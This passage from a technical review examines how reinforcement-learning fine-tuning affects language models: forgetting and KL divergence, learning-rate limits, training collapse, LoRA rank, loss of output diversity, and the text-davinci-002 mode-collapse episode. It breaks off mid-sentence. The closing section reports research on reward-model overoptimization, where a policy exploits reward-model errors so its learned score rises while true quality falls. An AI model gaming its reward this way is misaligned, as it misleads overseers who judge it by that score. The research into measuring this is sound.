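Here $\pi_0$ is the model before fine-tuning and $\pi$ the model after it. Computing this number requires no data from the old tasks, so a trainer could monitor it during a run.

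In one study, researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, using either GRPO without a KL penalty or supervised fine-tuning, with dozens of settings for each. At the same accuracy on the new task, GRPO preserved more of the model's performance on six general benchmarks than supervised fine-tuning did, and the difference was largest in mathematics. A quadratic function of the KL divergence explained 71% of the variance in forgetting across the language models.

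A smaller experiment allowed training to run to convergence. A three-layer network first learned to recognize clothing in pictures and to say whether a handwritten digit was odd or even, where any digit of the right parity counted as correct. The researchers then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Several possible predictors explained the following shares of the variance:

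| Predictor | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0 \,\|\, \pi)$ on the new task | 0.96 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation distance between the outputs | 0.80 |
| Change in weights (three measures) | 0.34 to 0.58 |
| Change in hidden activations (two measures) | 0.52 and 0.55 |

The strongest evidence for the law comes from experiments that controlled the training labels. Many different labellings are fully correct on the parity task, and Shenfeld and colleagues calculated the one closest in KL to the original network. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning caused about as much forgetting as the reinforcement learning itself. So the final distribution seems to matter more than the algorithm that produced it,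 and fresh sampling is one way to reach a nearby distribution.

They also tested whether the negative gradient explains the difference, as Lai and colleagues (2025) had proposed. On the chemistry questions, GRPO caused about as little forgetting as a version that rewarded correct answers and ignored wrong ones. Offline training caused more forgetting, with or without a negative gradient. The on-policy comparison is less informative than the offline one, because its two methods differ only by a baseline and GRPO's normalization, and the baseline does not change the gradient on average.

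### Doubts about the law

The theory behind the law is weaker than the experiments. Shenfeld and colleagues state that, for right-or-wrong rewards and under certain conditions, the policy gradient converges to the perfectly accurate policy with the smallest $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$. They picture training as an alternation between keeping the policy's correct answers and fitting the policy to them. Ordinary gradient steps can end elsewhere, as the earlier example with starting probabilities of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 shows, where only the first two answers are correct:

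| Final policy | $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$ |
|---|---|
| Both correct answers, still in the ratio 2 to 1 | 1.90 |
| Only the likelier correct answer, where exact gradient training ends | 2.30 |
| Only the rarer correct answer, as arbitrary labels might require | 3.00 |

Gradient training ends closer to the starting policy than imitating the rarer answer would, but not at the closest possible policy. The theorem and the law also use opposite directions of the KL divergence. In the law's direction, the divergence is infinite for all three final policies, because each gives the wrong answer zero probability.

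Another difficulty is that Self-SFT forgot more than GRPO. The initial model's correct answers follow its distribution conditional on being correct. Of all perfectly accurate distributions, this is the closest to the initial model in the theorem's direction of KL, so Self-SFT should forget very little if training matches it. One likely reason it forgot more is that the model saw only a finite sample and became too confident in those particular answers. The law could still hold if this overfitting also increased the KL divergence on the new task.

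The evidence covers models of moderate size and rewards from automatic checks. Shenfeld and colleagues say they cannot explain the mechanism behind the law and did not study online methods that use stale samples. In the chat experiment with ArmoRM, which is closer to human feedback, neither version of DPO showed much forgetting. The average over six general benchmarks rose from 68.7% to 70.4% with fixed data and to 70.2% with fresh data. On-policy sampling may therefore matter less for forgetting when the training answers don't move the model far from its usual behaviour.

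### Which explanations remain

The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO shows that new judgements about the policy's answers can speed up learning, but online training does better even without them. Coverage doesn't explain this advantage in general either, because the shuffled data covered the same answers as the online run but usually gave worse results under IPO. It remains a plausible explanation for losses without a negative gradient, and perhaps for larger models. The shuffled-data result doesn't contradict the coverage theorems, which assume that training finds the best fit to its data, because a few thousand gradient steps may not find it.

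The shuffled data also test the idea that online training benefits from first fitting a simple reward model. The smaller preference model had labelled those pairs, so the offline policy was trained on that model's judgements of a wide range of answers, but it still did worse than the online policy. The preference model's higher accuracy supports the claim that judging answers is easier than writing them, but a policy apparently needs more than accurate judgements from such a model.

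The way training treats rejected answers is a better candidate explanation. Under IPO, a shuffled run often directly lowers the probability of answers that the current policy would rarely write, whereas best-of-2 training never directly lowers an answer's probability and tolerated the same shuffling. The squeezing effect would predict this difference. These experiments can't rule out the similarity account, because none of them controlled how closely the rejected answers resembled the preferred ones. An experiment could separate the two explanations by varying that resemblance while keeping the age and probability of the rejected answers fixed.

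The experiments on forgetting separate the algorithm from the distribution it produces, but they don't establish that KL divergence on the new task causes forgetting. That divergence doesn't measure changes on the old prompts, so two updates with the same divergence could cause different amounts of forgetting, depending on the kernel between the new and old prompts. Measuring that kernel in runs matched for KL divergence would show how much of the remaining variation in forgetting it explains.

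## Learning rate: proved limits on step size and experiments that vary it

Chen and colleagues found that a lower learning rate reduced forgetting when a model trained on its own saved answers, but the model then learned less of the new task. The smaller steps may have led the model along a different path, on which it forgot less, or it may have followed the same path as at the higher rate and stopped earlier along it. Most experiments that vary the learning rate don't rule out either explanation.

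### A different path or a shorter one

The three-answer policy with rewards 1, 1 and 0 and starting probabilities 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85 shows how much depends on when one compares two runs. With exact gradients and no penalty:

| Learning rate | Steps | Mean reward | Odds of the likelier correct answer against the rarer one | KL divergence from the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 0.21 | 2.2 | 0.014 |
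| 10 | 2 | 0.988 | 10.6 | 1.98 |
| Very small | until the reward is 0.988 | 0.988 | 19.5 | 2.05 |

After two steps, the run with a learning rate of 10 has concentrated the policy far more than the run with a rate of 1, but less than very small steps would at equal reward. Each step widens the odds in proportion to the current difference between the two probabilities. With small steps, that difference is updated often, so the odds widen faster as it grows, whereas a run of two large steps uses only its values at the start of each step.

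Sampling noise has a separate effect. If $K$ steps with learning rate $\eta$ give $D = \eta K$, and each gradient averages $B$ answers with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$, the random part of the total movement has a standard deviation of

$$\eta\sqrt{K}\,\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt{B}} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{\eta D}{B}}$$

For the same $D$, a learning rate ten times higher gives about 3.2 times as much random movement, and a batch ten times larger cancels the increase. The formula treats errors at different steps as independent, but when a policy has two equally good answers, an early error grows instead of averaging out. This is why large steps and small groups scattered Geodesic's simulated runs.

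### A limit on the length of a step

In *On the Optimization Dynamics of RLVR*, Suk and Duan (2026) prove how long a training step can be if it is to be sure of raising the success rate. They consider one prompt and a verifiable reward of 1 or 0, so the mean reward $J$ is the success rate. The gradient $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ points in the direction that makes answer $y$ more likely. Let $g^+$ be its average over the policy's correct answers and $g^-$ its average over the wrong ones. The difference $g^+ - g^-$ is the gradient gap, and

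$$\nabla J = J(1-J)\,(g^+ - g^-)$$

When the policy rarely succeeds, the factor $J(1-J)$ makes the policy gradient tiny, although the gap itself can still be large.

A training step adds $\eta w$ to the parameters, where the vector $w$ has length at most 1. In this theory, $\eta$ limits the length of the step in parameter space and is not the learning rate that a trainer sets. The quantity

$$\Delta\mu = w \cdot (g^+ - g^-)$$

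measures how well the step is aligned with the gap. It is also the rate at which the log-odds of success begin to rise along the step. Two constants limit how long that rate stays accurate: $G$ is the greatest length of $\nabla \log \pi(y)$ for any answer, and $L$ bounds how fast this gradient changes as the parameters move. The proof rests on the inequality

$$\left|\,\log\frac{J_{k+1}}{1-J_{k+1}} - \log\frac{J_k}{1-J_k} - \eta\,\Delta\mu\,\right| \le (L + 8G^2)\,\eta^2$$

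The expected gain grows with $\eta$, while the possible error grows with $\eta^2$. If $\eta$ is at most $\Delta\mu/(2(L+8G^2))$, the error can cancel no more than half the gain. This limit is smaller when the step is poorly aligned or when the model's gradients are large or change quickly. A second condition, $\eta \le 1/(2\sqrt{L})$, rarely matters when the alignment is weak.

If every step has an alignment of at least $\Delta\mu$ and $\eta$ respects both limits, then after $K$ steps

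$$1 - J(K) \le \frac{1-J(0)}{J(0)}\,\exp\!\left(-\tfrac12\,\Delta\mu\,\eta K\right)$$

With a starting success rate of 0.2 and $\Delta\mu = 0.1$, the fraction in front is 4. Guaranteeing a success rate of 0.9 then requires $4e^{-0.05\,\eta K} \le 0.1$, so $\eta K$ must be about 74. With $L = G = 1$, the longest permitted step is 0.0056, so the guarantee requires about 13,300 steps. If the alignment were half as large, the guarantee would require four times as many steps, because each step would have to be half as long and would gain half as much per unit of length.

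Steps that shrink too quickly can also prevent success. If they shrink so fast that the log-odds can rise by at most 2 over the whole run, a policy that starts at 20% never gets above 65%, however long training continues.

### How success can fall although every step is well aimed

Suk and Duan also construct a case in which the success rate falls to zero even though every step has positive alignment. It has one correct answer with features $(0, 1)$ and two wrong answers with features $(1, 0)$ and $(-1, 0)$, up to a common scale. Each answer's logit is the inner product of its features with the parameters.

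With these features and $\eta = 0.2$, the parameters start at $(-0.067, 0)$, which slightly favours the second wrong answer. The first step moves them to $(0.067, -0.0018)$. This step helps at first, because it takes probability away from the more common wrong answer, but it is so long that it ends with the other wrong answer favoured by the same amount. The next step crosses back, and each crossing lowers the correct answer's logit by another 0.0018. The log-odds of success therefore fall by 0.0018 per step, whereas the first-order formula predicts a rise of 0.0071. The success rate drops from 33% to 10% in about 840 steps.

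The reason lies in the second-order term. For fixed features,

$$\Delta\log\frac{J}{1-J} \approx \eta\,\Delta\mu + \tfrac12\,\eta^2\,(V^+ - V^-)$$

where $V^+$ and $V^-$ are the variances of $w \cdot \nabla\log\pi(y)$ among correct and wrong answers. Here the two wrong answers lie in opposite directions, so $V^-$ is large, while a single correct answer has no variance. Suk and Duan argue that language models are often in a similar position, because wrong answers usually vary more than correct ones.

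However, the example needs a very unusual update, one that points about 87 degrees away from the true policy gradient. A step of length 0.2 along the true gradient would raise the log-odds of success by about 0.2. With a separate logit for each answer, exact gradients and rewards of 1 and 0, success keeps rising at any learning rate, because every step raises each correct answer's logit and lowers each wrong answer's. The theorem therefore shows that long steps are dangerous when the update has been turned away from the prompt's own gradient, which can happen because of sampling noise or the other prompts in a batch.

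The abstract calls the threshold sharp. The limits in the two proofs depend on $\Delta\mu$, $L$ and $G$ in the same way, but their constants are far apart. With $L = G = 1$ and $\Delta\mu = 0.01$, the convergence theorem covers steps up to 0.00056 and the failure theorem covers steps between 0.30 and 0.35. Neither theorem covers steps between 0.00056 and 0.30. The failure theorem also shows only that training collapses on at least one problem, so a run above the threshold may still succeed.

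### From step length to learning rate

Suppose a trainer follows the exact policy gradient with learning rate $\alpha$. The step then has length $\alpha\,|\nabla J|$, which is $\alpha J(1-J)$ times the length of the gap. Put into the limit on $\eta$, the length of the gap cancels, leaving

$$\alpha\,J(1-J) \le \frac{1}{2(L+8G^2)}$$

Since $J(1-J) \le 1/4$, any $\alpha$ up to $2/(L+8G^2)$ is safe throughout training. Policy gradient steps get shorter when alignment is weak, so the danger again comes from updates that differ from the exact gradient.

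The limit is lower for longer answers because the gradient of an answer's log-probability is a sum over its tokens. A finer version of the theorem gives a limit of roughly $\Delta\mu\,(1-J)/T$ for answers of typical length $T$. Standard GRPO divides each answer's gradient by the answer's length, which supplies the $1/T$ scaling that the limit requires. Dr. GRPO, a variant, lacks this scaling because it drops the division by length, along with the division by the standard deviation. Suk and Duan suggest that this explains why dividing by length makes training more stable.

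Their explanation for runs that stall below 100% success is weaker. As the success rate $J$ approaches 1, GRPO's step length shrinks like $\sqrt{J(1-J)}$, which is slower than the limit's factor of $1-J$. Relative to the limit, the steps are three times as long at a success rate of 0.9 as at 0.5, and ten times as long at 0.99. But the limit is only a sufficient condition, and the factor $1-J$ does not appear in the failure theorem. The full condition also contains a second bound that doesn't shrink as $J$ approaches 1, so short enough steps remain safe throughout.

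These formulas for GRPO assume plain gradient steps, for which a fixed learning rate is safe because the steps shorten automatically as the gradient shrinks. Adam largely removes this shortening. Its first step is almost exactly sign descent, which moves every parameter by the learning rate, so for a model with 7 billion parameters and a rate of $10^{-6}$ the step has a length of about 0.08, however small the gradient is.

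Suk and Duan trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on three sets of mathematics problems. Accuracy on held-out problems rose with the running total of $\eta\,\Delta\mu$, as the theory predicts. The agreement is partly by construction, because for short steps that total equals the change in the log-odds of success to first order. The runs also don't test the threshold, because they used only one learning rate per data set, $5 \times 10^{-6}$ for one and $10^{-6}$ for the other two.

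Their simulation with many prompts used 100 possible answers per prompt, a fixed learning rate, and exact gradients from one prompt at a time. Some of the 500 evaluation prompts improved quickly and others hardly at all. Prompts improved fastest when their alignment with the updates was close to that of the training prompts. A learning rate that is safe for most prompts in a batch may therefore be too high for others.

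### A sweep on fixed data

Anand, Pachika and colleagues (2026) varied the learning rate and the length of training together in *Performance, Efficiency and Collapse*. They trained six code models on 8,321 existing Python programs from CodeNet, a public collection of solutions to programming problems. The models didn't generate any of the training answers. The verifiable reward came from each program's recorded result and ranged from 1 for passing all tests to −1 for failing to compile. The loss was the average of $-\hat A \log \pi(y)$, where $\hat A$ is the program's advantage within a group of four.

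For the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 billion parameters, the share of problems solved at the first attempt on MBPP, a set of simple Python tasks, was as follows:

| Epoch | Rate $2 \times 10^{-6}$ | $1 \times 10^{-5}$ | $2 \times 10^{-5}$ | $3 \times 10^{-5}$ | $5 \times 10^{-5}$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 1% | 17% | 44% |
| 3 | 0% | 0% | 17% | 46% | 35% |
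| 4 | 0% | 7% | 44% | 48% | 4% |
| 5 | 0% | 17% | 46% | 38% | 4% |
| 6 | 0% | 26% | 40% | 9% | 7% |
| 7 | 0% | 19% | 38% | 0% | 5% |
| 8 | 0% | 33% | 2% | 16% | 10% |
| 9 | 0% | 23% | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 10 | 0% | 23% | 2% | 2% | 1% |

Most of the difference between the learning rates in the table could come from how far training had gone, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of epochs. After four epochs, the model does very well at a rate of $3 \times 10^{-5}$ and has collapsed at $5 \times 10^{-5}$, but the runs look much more alike when compared by this product. The four runs that learned anything peaked at products between $8 \times 10^{-5}$ and $12 \times 10^{-5}$. The run with the lowest rate scored zero, but it reached a product of only $2 \times 10^{-5}$, and the run at a rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$ also scored zero at that point.

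The model with 1.5 billion parameters doesn't follow this pattern as closely. At a learning rate of $1 \times 10^{-5}$, its score had fallen to 1% by the seventh epoch, a product of $7 \times 10^{-5}$. At $5 \times 10^{-5}$, it still scored 32% at a product of $15 \times 10^{-5}$. The lower rate didn't prevent the drop, and the number of passes over the same programs may matter as well as the distance.

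The loss helps explain why a lower learning rate doesn't prevent collapse. A wrong program with an advantage of −1 contributes $\log \pi(y)$ to the loss. This term has no lower limit, so training can always reduce the loss by making wrong programs less likely. There is no DPO weight $w$, PPO clipping or KL penalty to stop this. In on-policy training, the policy stops sampling a wrong answer once it has become rare, but a fixed data set supplies that answer in every epoch, so a lower learning rate only delays the damage.

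Measurements during training support this explanation. At the start, the models' most likely tokens mostly matched those in the data. As training went on, the logits of the data's tokens fell below those of the most likely tokens, usually faster in wrong programs than in correct ones. The variance of the log-probabilities stayed below 0.12 at learning rates of $10^{-6}$ or less and reached 3,224 in one run that collapsed. The squeezing effect would produce this kind of change when training keeps lowering the probability of already unlikely answers. Anand and colleagues recommend rates between $1 \times 10^{-5}$ and $5 \times 10^{-5}$ and stopping before the variance rises.

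Larger models collapsed too. At $1 \times 10^{-5}$, the Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 64% to 79% in one epoch and ended at zero after ten. These peaks probably overstate how well the method works, because Anand and colleagues chose the best rate and epoch on the same benchmark they report. When they repeated the 0.5-billion-parameter run at $3 \times 10^{-5}$, it peaked at 42% instead of 48%, a gap as large as the gaps between the peaks at some of the different rates.

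### When the learning rate changes the end point

The optimum of the standard objective depends on the KL strength $\beta$ but not on the learning rate. In *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, Hwang and Hwang (2026) work out when this holds. They study training without human feedback or a checker, in which a model samples several answers and earns a reward for agreeing with the majority. The model tends to collapse onto whichever answer was most common at the start. A strong enough exploration term, such as a pull toward the uniform distribution, can prevent this.

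The update is $\eta\,(V + cE)$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $V$ comes from the reward, $E$ comes from exploration, and $c$ sets the strength of exploration. The policy stops changing where $V + cE = 0$, which doesn't depend on $\eta$, so the learning rate affects only how quickly training gets there. For $n$ possible answers and a reward equal to the probability that another sample agrees, Hwang and Hwang prove that only collapsed policies are stable if $c$ is below $1/n$, and that every run ends at the uniform policy if $c$ is above $n/(4(n-1))$. With ten answers, these boundaries are 0.1 and 0.278, and between them the outcome depends on the starting policy.

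The result changes if exploration acts outside the gradient, for example if the trainer mixes a small share $\varepsilon$ of the uniform distribution into the policy after every step. The reward's effect is then proportional to $\eta$ but the mixing isn't, so the effective strength of exploration is $\varepsilon/\eta$. Suppose $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the policy chooses among ten answers, and steps are measured in KL divergence, as in mirror descent. A learning rate of 0.01 gives a strength of 1, well above the upper boundary. A learning rate of 0.2 gives a strength of 0.05, and the policy collapses. In this set-up, the learning rate changes where training ends even if every gradient is exact.

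A KL penalty in the loss belongs to the first case. GRPO is more complicated because it divides the advantages, but not the penalty, by the group's standard deviation. Hwang and Hwang calculate that, with ten answers, the majority reward and groups of 16, this division doubles the exploration strength needed to undo a collapse.

They tested the theory on a small network, on a Qwen model answering multiple-choice questions with one letter, and on free-form mathematics problems. In all three, the boundaries did not move when exploration went through the same update as the reward, but moved when it didn't. Their proof leaves out momentum and the way Adam's scaling depends on sampled gradients. It concerns where a long run settles, so it does not guarantee that two learning rates lead to the same policy after a fixed number of steps.

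### Schedules and low-rank adapters

Trainers rarely keep the learning rate constant. A common schedule raises it from near zero during a warm-up and then lowers it along a cosine curve. In *Structure Over Scale*, Kazakov and Javat (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO on hard mathematics problems, using verifiable rewards, no KL penalty and 64 answers per batch. With a constant learning rate, the policy collapsed immediately, whichever parameters they trained. A cosine schedule that warmed up over the first tenth of the run and ended at 15% of the peak rate prevented the collapse.

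This schedule has a warm-up and a later decay, which make its average rate only about 57% of the constant rate if the warm-up starts at zero and the peak equals the constant rate. The constant-rate runs collapsed immediately, so the decay is unlikely to be what prevented collapse under the schedule. The warm-up is a more likely explanation if the constant-rate runs had none. Adam has little gradient history to average over in its first steps, and without a warm-up it takes those steps at the full learning rate. A run with a warm-up followed by a constant rate would test this.

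Low-rank adapters make learning rates harder to compare. LoRA freezes a weight matrix $W_0$ and trains two thin matrices:

$$W = W_0 + \frac{a}{r}\,BA$$

Here $r$ is the rank and $a$ is a constant, which Kazakov and Javat set to 32. Adam's first step changes each weight by about the learning rate in full fine-tuning, whereas in LoRA it changes the entries of $B$ and $A$ by that amount. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the first change in $W$ also depends on $a/r$ and on the initial size of $A$. The same learning rate therefore produces different steps in the two methods, and a rate found by a sweep on one can't be carried over to the other. The factor $1/r$ makes the first update about equally large at every rank, but the size of later updates may still vary with rank.

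With one shared protocol for all ranks, the final accuracies were:

| Rank | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 128 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79.3% | 79.3% | 78.1% | 76.2% | 77.3% | 73.1% | 4.7% | 2.3% |

Kazakov and Javat describe the fall between ranks 64 and 128 as a boundary of stable optimization. The rank sweep alone doesn't show whether rank 128 would have worked with a lower learning rate. According to Kazakov and Javat, John Schulman and Thinking Machines Lab reported in 2025 that high ranks don't collapse and that constant learning rates are stable with large batches. Kazakov and Javat attribute the disagreement to differences in batch size, schedule and training length.

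They also tried larger batches, which should reduce the noise in each update, but rank 64 still collapsed at batch sizes of 128 and 256 with both random seeds. Each run made one pass over the data, so these batch sizes allowed only 337 and 168 updates, compared with 674 at a batch size of 64. The warm-up also shrank, from about 67 updates to 34 and 17. These runs therefore don't show whether larger batches would prevent the collapse over the same number of updates.

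### Comparing runs that moved equally far

For small movements, the KL divergence from the starting policy grows with the square of the distance moved, so ten times the learning rate over the same number of steps gives roughly a hundred times the divergence. In the three-answer example, the divergence after two steps rises from 0.014 to 1.98, a factor of about 140. Two such runs may behave differently only because one moved further. If they still differ at the same divergence or the same reward, the learning rate must have changed the path the policy took.

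Matching the product of learning rate and steps is an easier substitute, but under common training methods that product doesn't reliably predict the distance travelled. Adam rescales gradients, so the distance depends on how consistent they are from step to step. Its running average of past gradients also keeps moving the parameters after a batch in which all advantages are zero. When PPO takes several steps on one batch, a higher rate reaches the clipping limit sooner, so ten times the rate gives less than ten times the movement. Batch size changes the noise and, over a fixed number of epochs, the number of updates.

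In *Erased, Rerouted, or Rescaled?*, Li, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compared training objectives. They trained small transformers on artificial sequences and then gave a synthetic reward for choosing any token from the right class. Before this second stage, the model's preference among tokens of the same class depended on a second variable, which did not affect the reward. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of $\beta = 1$ and supervised fine-tuning reached the same reward, but the reinforcement-learned policy still responded to the second variable as strongly as the original model did, whereas the fine-tuned one kept only 15% of that response. Because the rewards were equal, unequal progress on the task can't explain the difference. Li and colleagues attribute it to whether the model or the supplier of the examples chooses among equally rewarded answers.

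The same design would work for comparing two learning rates instead of two objectives. Tang and colleagues come close by plotting win rate against KL divergence, but they pool the offline runs, so their plots don't separate the learning rates.

Shenfeld and colleagues propose a law relating forgetting to KL divergence, which provides indirect evidence about the learning rate from training with verifiable rewards and supervised fine-tuning. If the learning rate strongly affected forgetting independently of KL divergence, runs with equal KL divergence but different learning rates should have forgotten different amounts. The law fits closely in a small network, which suggests that any such effect is small there. It fits less closely in language models, so the effect could be larger there, although random variation between runs could explain some of the looser fit.

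A direct test for human feedback would be to train the same policy against the same reward model at several learning rates, with several seeds for each. Runs with lower learning rates would get longer schedules with more updates, and saved checkpoints would be compared at equal KL divergence on the same prompts. Because a learned reward can be wrong, human judges or a separate reward model would have to measure quality at each checkpoint. The test should also measure the variety of the answers. In the three-answer example, the policies trained with large and very small steps have the same mean reward and almost the same divergence, 1.98 and 2.05, but the odds between their two correct answers differ by almost a factor of two.

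## What measurements of trained models show

Every part of a model's training can contribute to the difference between the trained model and its starting point. If its answers have become less varied, the cause could be the reward, the example answers from an earlier stage or the optimizer. Researchers can separate these causes only by measuring the model against another that lacks the suspected cause but is otherwise alike.

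### Variety within a prompt and across prompts

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, trained models for such a comparison. They fine-tuned LLaMA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on example summaries of Reddit posts, then trained it with PPO against a reward model trained on human comparisons. They also tested best-of-16 sampling, which draws 16 summaries from the unchanged fine-tuned model and keeps the one with the highest score from the same reward model. The reward model alone therefore can't explain a difference between PPO and best-of-16.

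The researchers sampled 16 summaries for each of 500 posts. Per-input diversity compares the 16 summaries of one post, while across-input diversity compares single summaries of different posts. A model that always gave the same summary for a given post would have no per-input diversity but could still have high across-input diversity. The researchers measured both with three metrics: the number of distinct word sequences, the distance in meaning between sentence embeddings, and how often sentences contradict or imply one another.

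On the first two metrics, PPO reduced per-input diversity substantially and across-input diversity slightly. Across inputs, best-of-16 was about as varied as the fine-tuned model or more so, so selection by the reward model doesn't explain the small drop. It's harder to tell what caused the larger drop within each post, because selection also narrows a distribution and the main per-input comparison leaves out best-of-16. Keeping the best of 16 samples gives a KL divergence of $\log 16 - 15/16$, or about 1.8, from the fine-tuned model.

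The third metric showed no meaningful difference between the models. Initial tests on instruction-following models showed no clear difference in diversity either. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their metrics work better on short texts. They also note that RLHF models tend to write longer answers, which distorts most diversity scores.

A stronger KL penalty lowered both performance and per-input diversity. At the exact optimum, however, a stronger penalty keeps the policy closer to the fine-tuned model and should therefore preserve more of that model's diversity. Either training stopped far from the optimum or the metrics did not detect the diversity that remained.

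The same study tested the models on unfamiliar inputs, with GPT-4 as the judge. When the summarizers moved from Reddit posts to news articles, PPO still beat supervised fine-tuning, but both lost about the same amount of quality. In instruction following, PPO generalized clearly better only on the hardest test, which used multi-step instructions. Kirk and colleagues describe a trade-off between generalization and diversity, but the clearest evidence of better generalization and the clearest evidence of lower diversity come from different tasks.

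Newer work varies the data instead of the method. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) studies Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints from every stage. The Think and Instruct lines both went through supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning, but with different data. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped the first two stages. Across 13 models, 15 tasks and four metrics, the same method affected diversity differently depending on the data used earlier in training. The paper also found that the loss of diversity comes from the models' weights, not from the step-by-step format in which they write out their reasoning.

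Earlier data also determine the policy that each later stage starts from. DPO's squeezing effect is stronger when the starting distribution is more peaked, so two DPO stages with identical settings could cause different losses. The Olmo comparison fits this prediction but doesn't isolate the mechanism.

The effect of training on variety also depends on how variety is measured. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (2024) separates the spread of next-token predictions from the variety of whole outputs, and reports that supervised and reward-based training affected the two differently. For example, a model can choose evenly between "Sure" and "Certainly" and then give the same advice every time. Tomihari's finding that first-token entropy fell during GRPO therefore doesn't show that whole answers became less varied.

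The Kempner Institute's *Alignment Reduces Conceptual Diversity of Language Models* used ten open models to simulate populations of people, for example by asking which colours go with which words. Models aligned with human or AI feedback showed less variety. Released models usually also differ in other training stages, so this comparison can't show that feedback caused the whole reduction.

Some of the lost variety may have had little value. *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content* (Shypula, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes measuring diversity only among outputs that pass a quality threshold. Suppose a base model writes 16 stories, each with a different plot, but only four are readable, while a trained model writes 16 readable stories with eight different plots. The trained model has half as many plots overall but twice as many among readable stories.

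### The text-davinci-002 episode

In *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a researcher posting as janus compared OpenAI's base model davinci with its instruction-following model text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 gave nearly the same evasive answer every time, often assigning more than 99% probability to each token. When janus changed a sentence in the middle of the answer, the model usually adapted to the change, then returned to almost the same ending.

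When asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly preferred 97. The two models' rankings of the numbers seemed unrelated, so training had done more than exaggerate davinci's existing preferences.

A higher sampling temperature, which divides all logits by the same number, did not restore the variety. At a temperature of 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense. An invented distribution shows how this can happen. Let one token have a probability of 99%, let ten sensible alternatives share 0.99%, and let 50,000 senseless tokens share the remaining 0.01%:

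| Temperature | Favourite token | Ten sensible alternatives | 50,000 senseless tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 0.99% | 0.01% |
| 1.4 | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| 1.9 | 39% | 10% | 51% |

The senseless tokens overwhelm the sensible ones because there are so many of them.

*Mysteries of mode collapse* originally had "due to RLHF" in its title, but OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF. Nobody had objected during months of discussion with dozens of people. In *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, janus corrected the mistake and apologized for spreading it. A commenter then pointed to OpenAI's description of the actual method, FeedME, which is supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model answers that human raters had scored 7 out of 7.

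FeedME trains a model to imitate highly rated answers and never trains it against bad ones. If it produced the collapse, this kind of behaviour requires neither a negative gradient nor sampling from the current policy. But RLHF may still have contributed indirectly. Another commenter reported that, according to Jan Leike of OpenAI, the highly rated answers came from "a mix of previously trained models". If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 may have learned the behaviour from their answers.

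The observations were sound, even though the explanation was wrong. A commenter suggested comparing davinci and text-davinci-002 with text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with PPO. Even that comparison would leave the cause uncertain, since nobody outside OpenAI knew what data each model was trained on. Kirk and colleagues could say more about the cause because they trained the summarization models themselves.

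### When the reward rises and quality falls

A policy can also exploit errors in the reward model, so that its score keeps rising while the quality of its answers falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this by replacing human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models were trained on those labels. The researchers then optimized a policy against one of the smaller models and scored the policy's answers with the gold model, treating that score as the true reward.

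With $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}$, where $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, two formulas fitted the true reward:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta_g \log d)$$

The coefficients $\alpha$ and $\beta_g$ differ between the two methods, and $\beta_g$ is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty. The true reward of the starting policy is zero by definition. For reinforcement learning, setting the derivative $\alpha - \beta_g\log d - \beta_g$ to zero gives the peak:

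$$d_{\text{peak}} = e^{\alpha/\beta_g - 1}, \qquad R_{\text{peak}} = \beta_g\, d_{\text{peak}}$$

Take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta_g = 0.4$, values chosen only for illustration, and let the learned score rise in proportion to $d$, which is roughly how it behaved late in training:

| KL divergence | $d$ | Learned score | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.45 |
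| 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 0.79 |
| 148 | 12.2 | 12.2 | 0.00 |

Someone who watched only the learned score would see steady progress throughout. The peak's location is very sensitive to the coefficients. Lowering $\beta_g$ from 0.4 to 0.3 moves it from a KL divergence of 20 to 106.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas because they fitted the data. The one for reinforcement learning can't be right near the start, where its slope is infinite. The best-of-$n$ formula passed a stricter test, since they chose it using values of $n$ up to 1,000 and it then predicted the results up to 60,000.

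One question in the experiments asked what is full of holes but still holds water. The best of 10 answers from the policy was "A sponge", with a learned score of 0.23 and a true reward of 0.48. The best of 100 answers described a tornado, which the learned model scored at 0.90 although its true reward was −0.34. Results for single questions are noisy, though, and the best of 30,000 answers, about a pothole, did well on both scores.

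Random error in the reward model isn't enough to explain the decline. If the learned score were the true reward $X$ plus independent noise $Z$, both normally distributed, each point gained in the learned score would bring

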